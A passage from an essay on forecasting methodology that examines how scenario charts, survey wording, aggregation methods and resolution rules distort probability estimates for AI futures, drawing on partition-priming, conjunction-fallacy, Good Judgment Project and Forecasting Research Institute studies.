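A question can have the same effect without any chart. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, which repeats a 2003 experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich, discusses questions about whether Sunday will be the hottest day of the week. Someone who thinks of two possibilities, that Sunday will be the hottest or that it won't, may start from a probability of one half, while someone who compares Sunday with each of the other six days may start from one seventh.

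But this drift can't fully explain the car results. A student who gave every branch an equal share would put 4/7, or 57%, on the four branches that the first short tree merged into "all other problems", and 1/4, or 25%, on the merged branch, a fall of 32 percentage points. By the formula, a student who drifted only part of the way would show a smaller fall. The students' answers fell by 33 points with one short tree and 38 with the other, although their answers on the full tree were far from equal shares. Forgetting the missing causes, or trusting the person who drew the tree, presumably caused much of the rest of the fall.

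Ranges don't remove the problem. In two studies reported in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, the number of possibilities on the list also influenced the lower and upper bounds given by people without special training. In principle, someone could make a range wide enough to cover the answers that different lists would produce.

People also tend to make their ranges too narrow. Slovic and colleagues describe experiments in which people gave bounds that were supposed to have a 98% chance of containing the true value. About 2% of the true values should have fallen outside the bounds, but between 20% and 50% did. Experts did no better in one case, where seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each engineer's bounds were supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of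 them did. Since there was only one embankment, the engineers may all have made the same mistake, but that can happen to a panel of AI experts too. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 set its bounds in the same way, and an official review later concluded that they were too narrow.

### Stories that seem more likely than their endings

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year.

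An invasion and a suspension of relations together can't be more likely than a suspension alone, because every future with both includes a suspension. But the forecasters gave the combination an average probability of 0.47% and the suspension alone 0.14%. (These are geometric means, which a few very high answers raise less than they would an ordinary average.) In two other pairs of forecasts, the longer version's average was also higher, but only about 1.5 times the shorter version's, compared with more than three times for the suspension of relations.

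| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | Suspension of relations: 0.14% | Invasion of Poland, and suspension: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | 30% drop in US oil consumption: 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices, and the drop: 0.36% |
| Students | Flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | Earthquake in California that causes such a flood: 3.1% |

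Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy, a conjunction being two or more events that all happen. Each person saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves. Tversky and Kahneman thought this made the test more realistic, since people outside a laboratory rarely see the two versions side by side. Likewise, few readers of a detailed story about a Chinese strike will also see a chart labeled only "war".

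It's less obvious which group made the mistake. The invasion of Poland may have reminded people of a way for relations to collapse that the other group hadn't considered. In that case, some of the gap comes from the other group underestimating the chance of a suspension, and the story helped its readers. Tversky and Kahneman have another explanation, in which the story misled them. It is easier to judge how likely a suspension would be *if* the Soviet Union invaded Poland than to judge how likely both events are, and people's answer to the easier question raises their answer to the harder one. On a scenario chart, this means mistaking the conditional probability of the last branch for the probability of the whole path.

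Motives have a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman told students about a businessman under police investigation. Of the students who read that he might have "killed one of his employees", 23% thought this more likely than that he was a drug addict. The figure was 50% among students who read that he might have killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, although he could have had many other reasons. Stories about AI and world politics are full of motives, such as a government's fear of falling behind. The story inside one cell of RAND's grid could therefore seem more probable to readers than the cell itself.

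People still committed the fallacy when real money was at stake. Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a sequence of colours they chose came up in rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Two of the sequences were the same except that one had an extra green at the start. The longer one could never come up without the shorter one, but it looked more like what such a die would produce. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence.

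Changing the question can help a great deal. When students estimated the percentage of men in a health survey who had had a heart attack, and the percentage who were over 55 *and* had had one, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group.

| Version of the question | Students who made the error |
|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
| Percentages, after estimating how many of the men were over 55 | 31% |
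| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, after estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

Someone who wanted estimates for an AI chart could borrow both changes by first asking in how many of 100 possible futures China strikes American AI facilities, and then in how many it strikes and a war follows. But 100 futures are harder to imagine than 100 men, so the improvement might be smaller. Tversky and Kahneman also acknowledge that they designed their problems to produce errors, so the percentages don't show how often people make these errors in ordinary life.

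In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions* (Fischhoff, 1985), people estimated the probability that three independent events would all happen. Fewer than half consistently rated the combination as no more likely than its least likely event. As a group, they greatly overestimated the combined probability.

This error is the opposite of the multiple-stage fallacy, but both can occur. People tend to overestimate the probability of a whole path when they judge it at once, but they may underestimate each step after the first when they multiply. Fischhoff could tell that people's direct estimates were too high because multiplying gives the correct answer for independent events. The steps toward an AI catastrophe aren't independent, and nobody knows the correct answer. An estimator could still try both methods and look harder at the steps if the results differ widely.

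Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could help stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is possible. But they thought scenarios could be highly misleading as the main way to estimate probabilities, partly because they favour outcomes at the end of a chain of likely steps. A careful plan that succeeds makes a good story. The plan may be just as likely to fail, but it can fail in many different ways, each improbable, so a single story covers little of the total chance of failure.

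### Experts who imagined too much

Scenario consultants promise to reduce clients' overconfidence by getting them to imagine a wider range of futures. Philip Tetlock, a political psychologist, tested scenario exercises on political experts and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to a 2006 summary on the economics site Econlib, the exercises covered the possible break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy.

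Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for the Canadian outcomes added up to 158%. As the experts imagined Quebec leaving, then Alberta drifting toward the United States, they found each story more believable without finding the others less so.

Support theory would predict this for people who unpack every outcome in turn. The students with the car diagram had to make their numbers add up to 100, so they could give the visible causes more only by giving "all other problems" less. Tetlock's experts evidently didn't have to make their numbers add up to 100, and their totals grew instead.

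The experts also became less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. Dividing every number by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100% but might not restore their accuracy. Suppose an expert starts with an 80% chance that Canada stays together and a 20% chance that it breaks up, and after the exercise gives them 85% and 73%. Dividing by 1.58 gives 54% and 46%, so the estimated chance of a break-up has more than doubled without any new evidence.

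The total of 158% is stronger evidence than the loss of accuracy. Such a total is wrong whatever happens in Canada, whereas the experts' accuracy depended on how a few events turned out. In 1995, Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by only about one percentage point. If slightly more had voted for it, the experts who took the break-up stories seriously might have looked perceptive.

Tetlock's best forecasters were usually "foxes", his term for open-minded experts who draw on many different ideas. "Hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, usually did worse. But in the scenario exercises, foxes working on their own specialty made the largest errors. Hedgehogs avoided these errors by dismissing the odd stories. The people most willing to think through an AI scenario chart may therefore be the ones it misleads most. Slovic and colleagues had described a similar effect in public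 debate. In the 1970s, leading genetic researchers drew attention to remote dangers in their own work, and quickly regretted it when people began to treat the hypothetical dangers as real.

### Teaching forecasters to build scenarios

Tetlock later helped run a much larger experiment, in which forecasters became more accurate after learning to build scenarios. It was part of the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence services. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the results.

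In the first year, which ran from September 2011 to April 2012, the team randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to different kinds of training and ways of working. Some got no training, and some got about 45 minutes of scenario training, which taught them to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. It also warned them against predicting too much change and against giving a complete set of mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. *Better forecasting*, a summary of the project's methods, adds that they learned to question their assumptions and consider best and worst cases.

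A third group got probability training of the same length, which taught them to look for similar past cases, average estimates from sources such as polls and expert panels, and watch for overconfidence.

Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a forecast and what happened. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. The table compares the three kinds of training on questions that stayed open for at least a month. Each figure is a simple average across volunteers who worked alone, those who could see other people's forecasts, and those who worked in teams.

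| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Scenario training helped in the first week but made almost no difference after that, while probability training helped throughout. Perhaps imagining possibilities is most useful when there is little news, which would be encouraging for AI charts. But these comparisons are rough, because the volunteers chose which questions to answer. When Mellers and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, both kinds of training beat no training, and probability training beat scenario training by a smaller margin.

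Only probability training continued into the second year, and it worked again. The evidence for scenario training therefore comes from one year and 85 questions.

It isn't clear why scenarios helped these volunteers and hurt Tetlock's experts. The volunteers had been warned about the errors that the experts made, which may be the whole explanation. But no group got only the warnings or only the advice on imagining more futures, so their effects can't be separated. The volunteers also learned a general method, whereas the experts spent their time on vivid stories about the outcomes they then had to judge.

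The tournament's questions were also much more clearly defined than an AI chart. They stayed open for 102 days on average, and most asked whether a particular event would happen by a particular date. "Yes" and "no" cover every possible answer to such a question, so the volunteers didn't have to notice a missing branch. The trial shows that people can learn to forecast better when they have a complete list of outcomes, which readers of an AI chart usually don't.

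None of these experiments used a chart of AI futures. A researcher could test one quite cheaply by showing some readers *Trajectories to 2036* as it is, others a version with residual branches, and others a version with rough ranges as well. A fourth group would see no chart, because comparing two versions of a tree, as the car experiments did, can't show whether people are better off without one. Everyone would then estimate the chance of a war between the United States and China by 2037, and the chance that human-level AI hasn't arrived by then. It would take years to learn which group was most accurate, but if readers of the original chart thought it far less likely that human-level AI wouldn't arrive by 2037 than people who saw no chart did, that would be good evidence that the chart's missing branches mislead.

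## Surveys and markets that put numbers on AI scenarios

Some researchers have asked experts, forecasters or traders for the numbers that most scenario charts leave out. The largest of these projects is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presents its first results, published that November. The project recruited 339 experts from industry, universities and policy groups, and also surveyed members of the public and superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments.

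### Slow, moderate or rapid

One of the panel's first questions uses three scenarios for the end of 2030. They describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. On average, the experts gave 28% to "slow" and 23% to "rapid", which leaves about 49% for "moderate".

| Scenario | Software | Research | Robots at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance jobs that would take a person about a day | Good literature reviews, but people make nearly all the breakthroughs | Can load a dishwasher in some homes |
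| Moderate | Almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | Rapid advances in areas such as solar cells | Wash dishes as fast as people do |
| Rapid | Better than every human freelancer | Years of work in months or days | Can help in any home in the world |

The list of scenarios has no "none of these" option. Yarrow Bouchard considers even the slow scenario close to AGI, and in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* wanted the lowest scenario to be a future in which AI more or less stagnates. Bouchard later put the chance of AI reaching the slow scenario by the end of 2030 at well under 0.1%. On that view, nearly all of the probability belongs to a scenario that the institute left out.

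Bouchard's best evidence was about robots. The median Metaculus forecast for a "reliable and general household robot" was mid-2032, more than a year after the slow scenario's deadline. But the robot in that scenario is slower than most people, needs a consistent environment and sometimes needs help, so it may arrive well before a reliable one. AI has also improved so much in 2026 that the software part of the scenario now looks modest.

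Other people read the same scenario as almost no progress. Connacher Murphy and colleagues summarised it as a future in which AI's abilities level off near those of 2025. Murphy, the report's first author, told Bouchard that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Because these readings differ so much, two experts could both give the slow scenario a 30% probability and mean very different things.

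Murphy defended the short list as a trade-off between brevity and completeness, because more scenarios would mean more reading, and overburdened respondents give worse answers. Murphy added that other questions in the survey covered a wider range of outcomes.

That is a good argument against adding a fourth detailed scenario, because the question was already three and a half pages long, but a weaker one against a residual branch. "Less progress than in the slow scenario" would take one line. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute and mostly defended the survey, agreed that it could perhaps have included such an option.

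Tereick doubted that the omission had much effect, because the average expert gave "slow" only 28%, so most respondents evidently didn't consider it a high bar. Bouchard replied that a defender of the survey could have explained away any result. If "slow" had received 95%, the defender could have said that the experts saw past the wording. Bouchard is right that asking only one version of a question can't reveal the effect of its wording. Fischhoff and colleagues could measure the effect of their shortened car diagrams only because another group saw the full one.

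### A share of the vote

The institute also mistakenly reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, when it had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. Bouchard compared this to an election forecast. If a forecaster expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may be much higher than 55%.

The forum writer titotal, in *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, separated three questions that the report had mixed up. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. The panelist also thinks the panel will probably recognise rapid progress if it happens (90%), but might pick "rapid" even if it doesn't (20%). The chance that the panel picks "rapid" is then

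0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 0.36.

The share of panelists who pick a scenario is a third quantity, and the best estimate depends on how the institute scores the answers. The institute penalises squared errors, so a panelist should give the average of the possible shares, weighted by their probabilities. If it penalised absolute errors instead, the panelist should give the share expected in the likelier case, where progress isn't rapid. The table shows titotal's results for someone with roughly these beliefs.

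| What the panelist estimates | Best answer |
|---|---|
| The chance that progress is rapid | 23% |
| The chance that the panel picks "rapid" | 36% |
| The share of panelists who pick "rapid" (squared errors) | About 35% |
| The share of panelists who pick "rapid" (plain errors) | About 20% |

If every panelist would pick "rapid" when it was true and nobody would pick it otherwise, a 23% probability would give an expected share of 23%. The institute's mistake would matter little if the scenarios were that easy to tell apart. But people disagreed about whether the slow scenario described 2025 or something close to AGI, so the 2030 panel may well be split too. Someone who expected it to split evenly whatever happened would give each scenario a third, and that answer would contain no information about AI.

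The institute had good reasons for asking about votes. If people still disagree in 2030 about whether "rapid progress" happened, nobody can score a forecast of it, but anyone can count the panel's answers. Ezra Karger, who also co-wrote the report, wanted to separate a stubborn panelist's own views from that panelist's estimate of what everyone else would say. titotal would also have asked for the probability of each scenario.

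By early December 2025, the institute had corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". Karger maintained that the error didn't greatly affect the report's five main findings, and titotal accepted that it didn't undermine the report as a whole.

Some respondents may have misunderstood what they were estimating, which the correction can't fix. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, admitted he had thought he was predicting which scenario would get the most votes. If others did the same, the 23% mixes answers to different questions.

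### Probabilities for the same three scenarios

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, put the same scenarios to a different group between October 2025 and February 2026, and this time they asked for probabilities. They checked that each person's answers added up to one and invited people to revise answers that didn't. These are the averages:

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
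|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

Every group gave "rapid" less than LEAP's 23%. The better wording may not explain the difference, because the respondents were different too. The later survey also showed its respondents the earlier panel's average vote shares (29.8%, 47.9% and 22.3%), which may have pulled their answers toward LEAP's results.

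The new wording didn't fully remove the old problem either. Respondents estimated the probability that each scenario would be the one a panel of experts chose most often, which matches the 36% line in titotal's example, not the 23% line. Karger and colleagues describe the results in places as probabilities that the world will end up in each scenario, although they did tell respondents to allow for disagreement among the experts.

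The choice of respondents also seems to matter. Karger and colleagues compared their survey results with those from LEAP, whose members answered a shorter version in February and March 2026. The median economist on LEAP gave "rapid" a 20% probability, twice as much as the median economist in the longer survey. Timing could explain some of the gap, since the longer survey began four months earlier, but selection is also a plausible cause. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 of them (3%) completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists selection bias, framing and anchoring among the main limits of expert surveys.

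Experts within a group disagreed even more. Among the AI experts, the middle half of the answers for "slow" ran from 16.5% to 60%. A chart-maker could print that as a rough range, as long as readers understood that it shows how much experts differ, not how wrong they might be as a group.

Karger and colleagues also asked what would happen to the economy in each scenario. Economists' median forecast for annual US growth up to 2030 was 2.5% overall and 3.3% if AI progress was rapid. Most of the experts' disagreement about the long run came from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less came from different views of how soon it would arrive. If the same holds for world politics, most of the disagreement would remain even with better numbers at the first node of an AI chart, because it would be about the branches after that node.

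### Medians that don't add up

In February and March 2026, the median forecasts from LEAP's experts were 23.7% for "slow", 50.2% for "moderate" and 20.0% for "rapid", which add up to 93.9%. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the medians for all experts were 30%, 50% and 10%, which add up to 90%. That total falls short of 100% because the researchers took the median for each scenario separately, not because a scenario is missing.

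A small example shows how. Suppose three experts each give one scenario 80% and the other two 10%, and each favours a different scenario.

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 80% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Second expert | 10% | 80% | 10% | 100% |
| Third expert | 10% | 10% | 80% | 100% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Average | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |

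The median stays the same however high the highest answer is, so it loses most of the probability that each expert put on a favourite. If each person's answers add up to 100%, the averages do too, so Murphy and colleagues used averages for the scenario question. But a few extreme answers can move an average a long way.

An older survey has a much larger gap. In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent questions to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, and 75 replied. The respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely each of five named scenarios, or "other scenarios", was to have been the cause. The median for each named scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%.

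The six medians therefore add up to between 5 × 10% + 20% = 70% and 5 × 12.5% + 20% = 82.5%. "Other scenarios" already covers any unnamed scenarios, so the missing 17.5% to 30% does not belong to them. You would expect this shortfall if many researchers favoured one or two scenarios but disagreed about which.

The residual branch, "other scenarios," had the highest median of the six, at 20%, and a chart with only the five named scenarios would have left it out. The students and mechanics who saw a shortened car diagram gave "all other problems" far too little probability, whereas these researchers thought their field's best-known scenarios left out a good deal. The researchers may have been more used to thinking about what a list omits. "Other scenarios" covers many possibilities, so its 20% doesn't mean that any one of them was more likely than a named scenario.

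### What the panel expected in 2026

LEAP asked some of its first questions again between April 20 and May 11, 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers. One question uses the statistician Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Murphy had cited this question as one that covers more of the possible outcomes, because its lower levels include AI mattering very little.

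For 2040, the average expert gave a 35% chance to level 8, a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Level 9, which includes agriculture, got 24%, and level 10, comparable to the rise of humans, got 11%. The remaining 30% went to levels below 8.

The institute reported that experts now expected a larger impact than they had nine months earlier. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by as much, so much of the movement cancelled out in the averages. Surveying the same people again reveals these individual changes, which separate surveys of different people can't.

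The panel also estimated when AGI would arrive, which is roughly the trigger event that *Trajectories to 2036* depends on. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, at some point before 2100, that AGI existed. If so, the median expert gave a 25% chance that this would happen by 2039 and a 50% chance that it would happen by 2050. The second pair of numbers is conditional on the first, so the overall chances are lower:

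by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20;

by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40.

Someone who reads 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not has missed the condition. On these figures, the overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. (Multiplying medians from different people is a rough method, but it is close enough to show the difference.)

The chance of AGI by 2036 must then be below 20%, so more than 80% of the probability would fall outside *Trajectories to 2036*, which is probably too much. The panel's definition is more demanding than the chart's, since it requires AI to beat most professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The panel may also have expected progress to be too slow. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person up to 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation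 group METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, and AI has improved a lot since then.

In the next wave, LEAP asked about a global catastrophe from AI that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave this a 0.08% chance by 2030 if AI progress is slow and a 1% chance if it is rapid. A scenario chart needs conditional probabilities like these for its branches.

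They can be combined with the scenario probabilities even without a figure for moderate progress. Suppose "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" have probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%, which is close to what the surveys found. The risk under moderate progress presumably lies between the other two. If it is as low as 0.08%, the overall risk is

0.3 × 0.08% + 0.5 × 0.08% + 0.2 × 1% ≈ 0.26%,

and if it is as high as 1%, the overall risk is about 0.72%. A missing number therefore doesn't have to stop the calculation, though it makes the answer wider. At the low end, more than three-quarters of the risk comes from the rapid scenario, which is the least likely of the three.

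### The closest option

LEAP dealt with futures that fit none of its scenarios by asking respondents for the best match. Questions on Metaculus, where people submit probabilities, and Manifold, where they bet with play money, have used a similar approach for the five worlds that Aaronson and Barak named. The two sites' questions have different deadlines and different rules for deciding which world has come true, and their forecasts also differ.

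The question resolves to whichever of the five worlds is closest to what happens, so their probabilities add up to 100% even though Aaronson and Barak said the future might match none of them. The rule spreads the probability of that outcome across the five options, so readers can't see it separately.

Suppose a forecaster thinks each world has a 10% chance of being a clear match, with a 50% chance that none will fit well. If none does, the forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that the judges will pick Futurama and a 40% chance that they will pick AI-Dystopia.

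| World | Chance of a clear match | Forecast under the "closest option" rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 10% | 10% |
| Futurama | 10% | 40% |
| AI-Dystopia | 10% | 30% |
| Singularia | 10% | 10% |
| Paperclipalypse | 10% | 10% |
| None of them | 50% | – |

The forecaster considers a world like Futurama and a world like Singularia equally likely, but the right-hand column makes Futurama look four times as likely because it reflects a guess about how a judge would classify the awkward cases. A different judge could reverse the figures for Futurama and AI-Dystopia without anyone changing their mind about AI.

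Different deadlines can have the same effect. If AI stalls for ten years and then transforms the economy, a question with an early deadline could resolve to AI-Fizzle and one with a late deadline to Futurama. Two sites could therefore show very different numbers for AI-Fizzle even if the same people had forecast on both. Anyone who uses such a number in a chart also needs the question's deadline and resolution rule.

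A market price for Paperclipalypse is also likely to be too low. Traders have little reason to bet on human extinction, because they won't be alive to collect if they're right. The same goes for any end state that would destroy the market.

### Two complete sets of numbers

A few people have given a probability to every outcome in their list. The appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* (2026) assigns probabilities of 5%, 50% and 45% to its projections for the next three years. These add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for a future that doesn't resemble any of the projections.

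The 50% could be reasonable if the projections are broad labels, in which case the numbers again mean something like "closest option", but it would be far too confident if they are detailed stories. Readers need to know which kind of probability it is before comparing it with other figures.

As with Sullivan and Feldman's grid, probabilities built from separate drivers depend on how the drivers are linked. If a scenario needs both plentiful computing power and light regulation, and each has a 50% chance, the scenario's chance could be anything from 0%, if the two never occur together, to 50%, if they always do.

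*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* is closer in subject to *Trajectories to 2036*. It assigns a probability of 1/6 to a unipolar outcome (one dominant power), 1/4 to a multipolar outcome (several dominant powers), and 7/12 to a catastrophe. These probabilities add up to one.

But the author set some outcomes aside, so the three fractions are conditional on none of those outcomes happening. If the excluded outcomes had a combined 30% chance, the overall chance of a catastrophe would be 0.7 × 7/12, or 41%, instead of 58%.

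The fractions do have one advantage over a figure like 58.3%. Nobody is likely to mistake seven twelfths for a measurement.

### Percentages and odds

The format of the answer can change an estimate even when the list of outcomes is complete. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 in two formats. When they answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered with odds of "1 in X", and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

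Bouchard cites this result without saying who the respondents were, so we can't assume that experts are as easy to sway. The two versions also differed in more than their units, since only the odds version included examples of rare events. Those examples may have reminded people how small a probability can be, or led them to think the researchers wanted a tiny number.

Murphy replied that the result concerns the difficulty of measuring very low probabilities and shouldn't count against survey questions in general. That seems right for most branches on an AI chart. Someone who thinks moderate progress has a 50% chance is unlikely to answer "1 in 15 million" just because the format has changed. But the worst end states may have very low probabilities, and people most want numbers for those.

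Wording can also matter for more likely events. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for a 50% chance of full automation was 2047 when the question was about all tasks and 2116 when it was about all occupations. Bouchard thinks the two dates should be about the same because an occupation is a set of tasks. Murphy thinks people can reasonably see a difference. Either way, if a chart-maker labels a node "human-level AI" without specifying tasks or occupations, its date could differ by 69 years depending on which is meant.

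Asking the same people in both formats is an easy precaution. If their answers are close, the format probably doesn't matter much. If they are as far apart as 5% and 1 in 15 million, averaging them won't help, because the ordinary average is 2.5% and the geometric mean is about 1 in 17,000, a more than 400-fold difference. It would be better to show people both their answers and ask which one, if either, they still believe.

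## How accurate geopolitical probabilities have been

People's probabilities can contain useful information even when they shift with the wording of a question. Researchers test whether they do by comparing past forecasts with what happened. They have done this for nearly a million forecasts about world politics, though most covered only the next few months.

### Scoring a forecast

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, give the example of a forecaster who sees a 60% chance that Bashar al-Assad will lose the Syrian presidency by the end of 2018. The Brier score, in the version they use, is the squared gap between forecast and outcome:

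Assad goes: (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16;

Assad stays: (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36.

Assad stayed until December 2024, so the forecaster would have scored 0.36. The training trial also counted the gap for the opposite outcome, which made its scores twice as large. In the version used here, a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, and the worst possible score is 1.

Forecasters can't expect to improve their scores by exaggerating. A forecaster who thinks an event is 60% likely and says so has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Saying 90% instead raises the expected score to 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, which is worse.

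One score is little evidence of a forecaster's skill, since 60% may have been a fair estimate of Assad's chances. With many forecasts, a researcher can check calibration, but even a well-calibrated forecaster may not know which events are more likely than others. Suppose ten countries out of 100 will change their borders. A forecaster who gives every country 10% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.09, but has no idea which ten it will be. Another gives 50% to each of 20 countries that include all ten, and 0% to the rest. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but gets a better score, 0.05.

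### How precise the numbers can be

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were good.

Friedman and colleagues estimated how much information such phrases lose, using 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. 1,832 people made these forecasts between 2011 and 2015 on 380 yes-or-no questions. The researchers couldn't score phrases directly, because "high confidence" could mean 70% or 90%, so they divided the scale from 0% to 100% into bins and rounded each forecast to the middle of its bin. With three equal bins, for instance, 70% and 95% both become 83.3%.

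Three bins correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and two correspond to phrases like "we judge", which convey only that something is probably true. US intelligence analysts also have an official list of terms that divides the probability scale into seven unequal bins. The table shows how much worse the Brier scores became on the median question.

| Forecasters | Seven official bins | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
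|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.9% | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.6% | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained people working in teams | 0.9% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Superforecasters lost the most accuracy from rounding, but their percentage losses look large partly because their original scores were so close to zero. Someone who gives 3% to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0009. Rounding that forecast to 16.7%, the middle of the lowest of three bins, makes the score 0.028, about 31 times as bad, though both forecasts rated the event unlikely.

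Education, numeracy and thinking style were weak predictors of who could make fine distinctions between probabilities. Accuracy, training and teamwork were better predictors, so a chart-maker choosing forecasters should care more about their forecasting records than their degrees.

These results also suggest how wide a useful range should be. On the average question, about six bins, each about 16 percentage points wide, were enough to avoid any measurable loss of accuracy. The average superforecaster needed about 11 bins, each about 9 points wide. For most people, then, a range much narrower than 15 points adds no measurable accuracy. A 33-point range loses some accuracy and a 50-point range loses a good deal more, but even the 50-point range keeps some of the information.

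The right width also depends on where the range falls. Rounding superforecasters' probabilities to the middle of their bin worsened their scores by about 1% for forecasts between 43% and 56%, but by 32% for forecasts below 15%. Rounding to the official terms worsened scores less than rounding to seven equal bins, because the official terms have narrow bins near 0% and 100%. But for forecasters as a whole, rounding the most extreme forecasts slightly improved the median score. A range of 0% to 15% for a war therefore discards a lot of information if a superforecaster could have said 2%, but perhaps none if the estimate came from an ordinary forecaster.

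This is evidence about the narrowest range worth printing. Friedman and colleagues started with precise forecasts and rounded them into bins. Someone estimating the chance of a war over human-level AI may not know whether it is 5% or 40%, and shouldn't narrow that range to match the study. The study's forecasts were made an average of 76 days before their questions closed. For forecasts ten years ahead, the useful bins are probably wider, but nobody has measured by how much.

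### Borders and bombs, 25 years later

A much smaller study covers the longer periods used in scenario charts. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 against events up to 2022. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidate nuclear powers would have a declared nuclear weapon, backed by a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about secessions and border changes.

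The study compares specialists with well-educated generalists and with two simple rules. One rule gives every change a probability of 0%, and the other bases every probability on how often change actually occurred over the period, which nobody could have known in advance. Lower scores are better.

| Subject and period | No change | Actual rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
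| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Nuclear specialists tied with the simple rules at five years but clearly beat them at 10 and 25. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened, compared with 52% for generalists. They weren't simply rating every change as likely, since they gave an average of 9% to the changes that didn't happen, compared with 13% for generalists.

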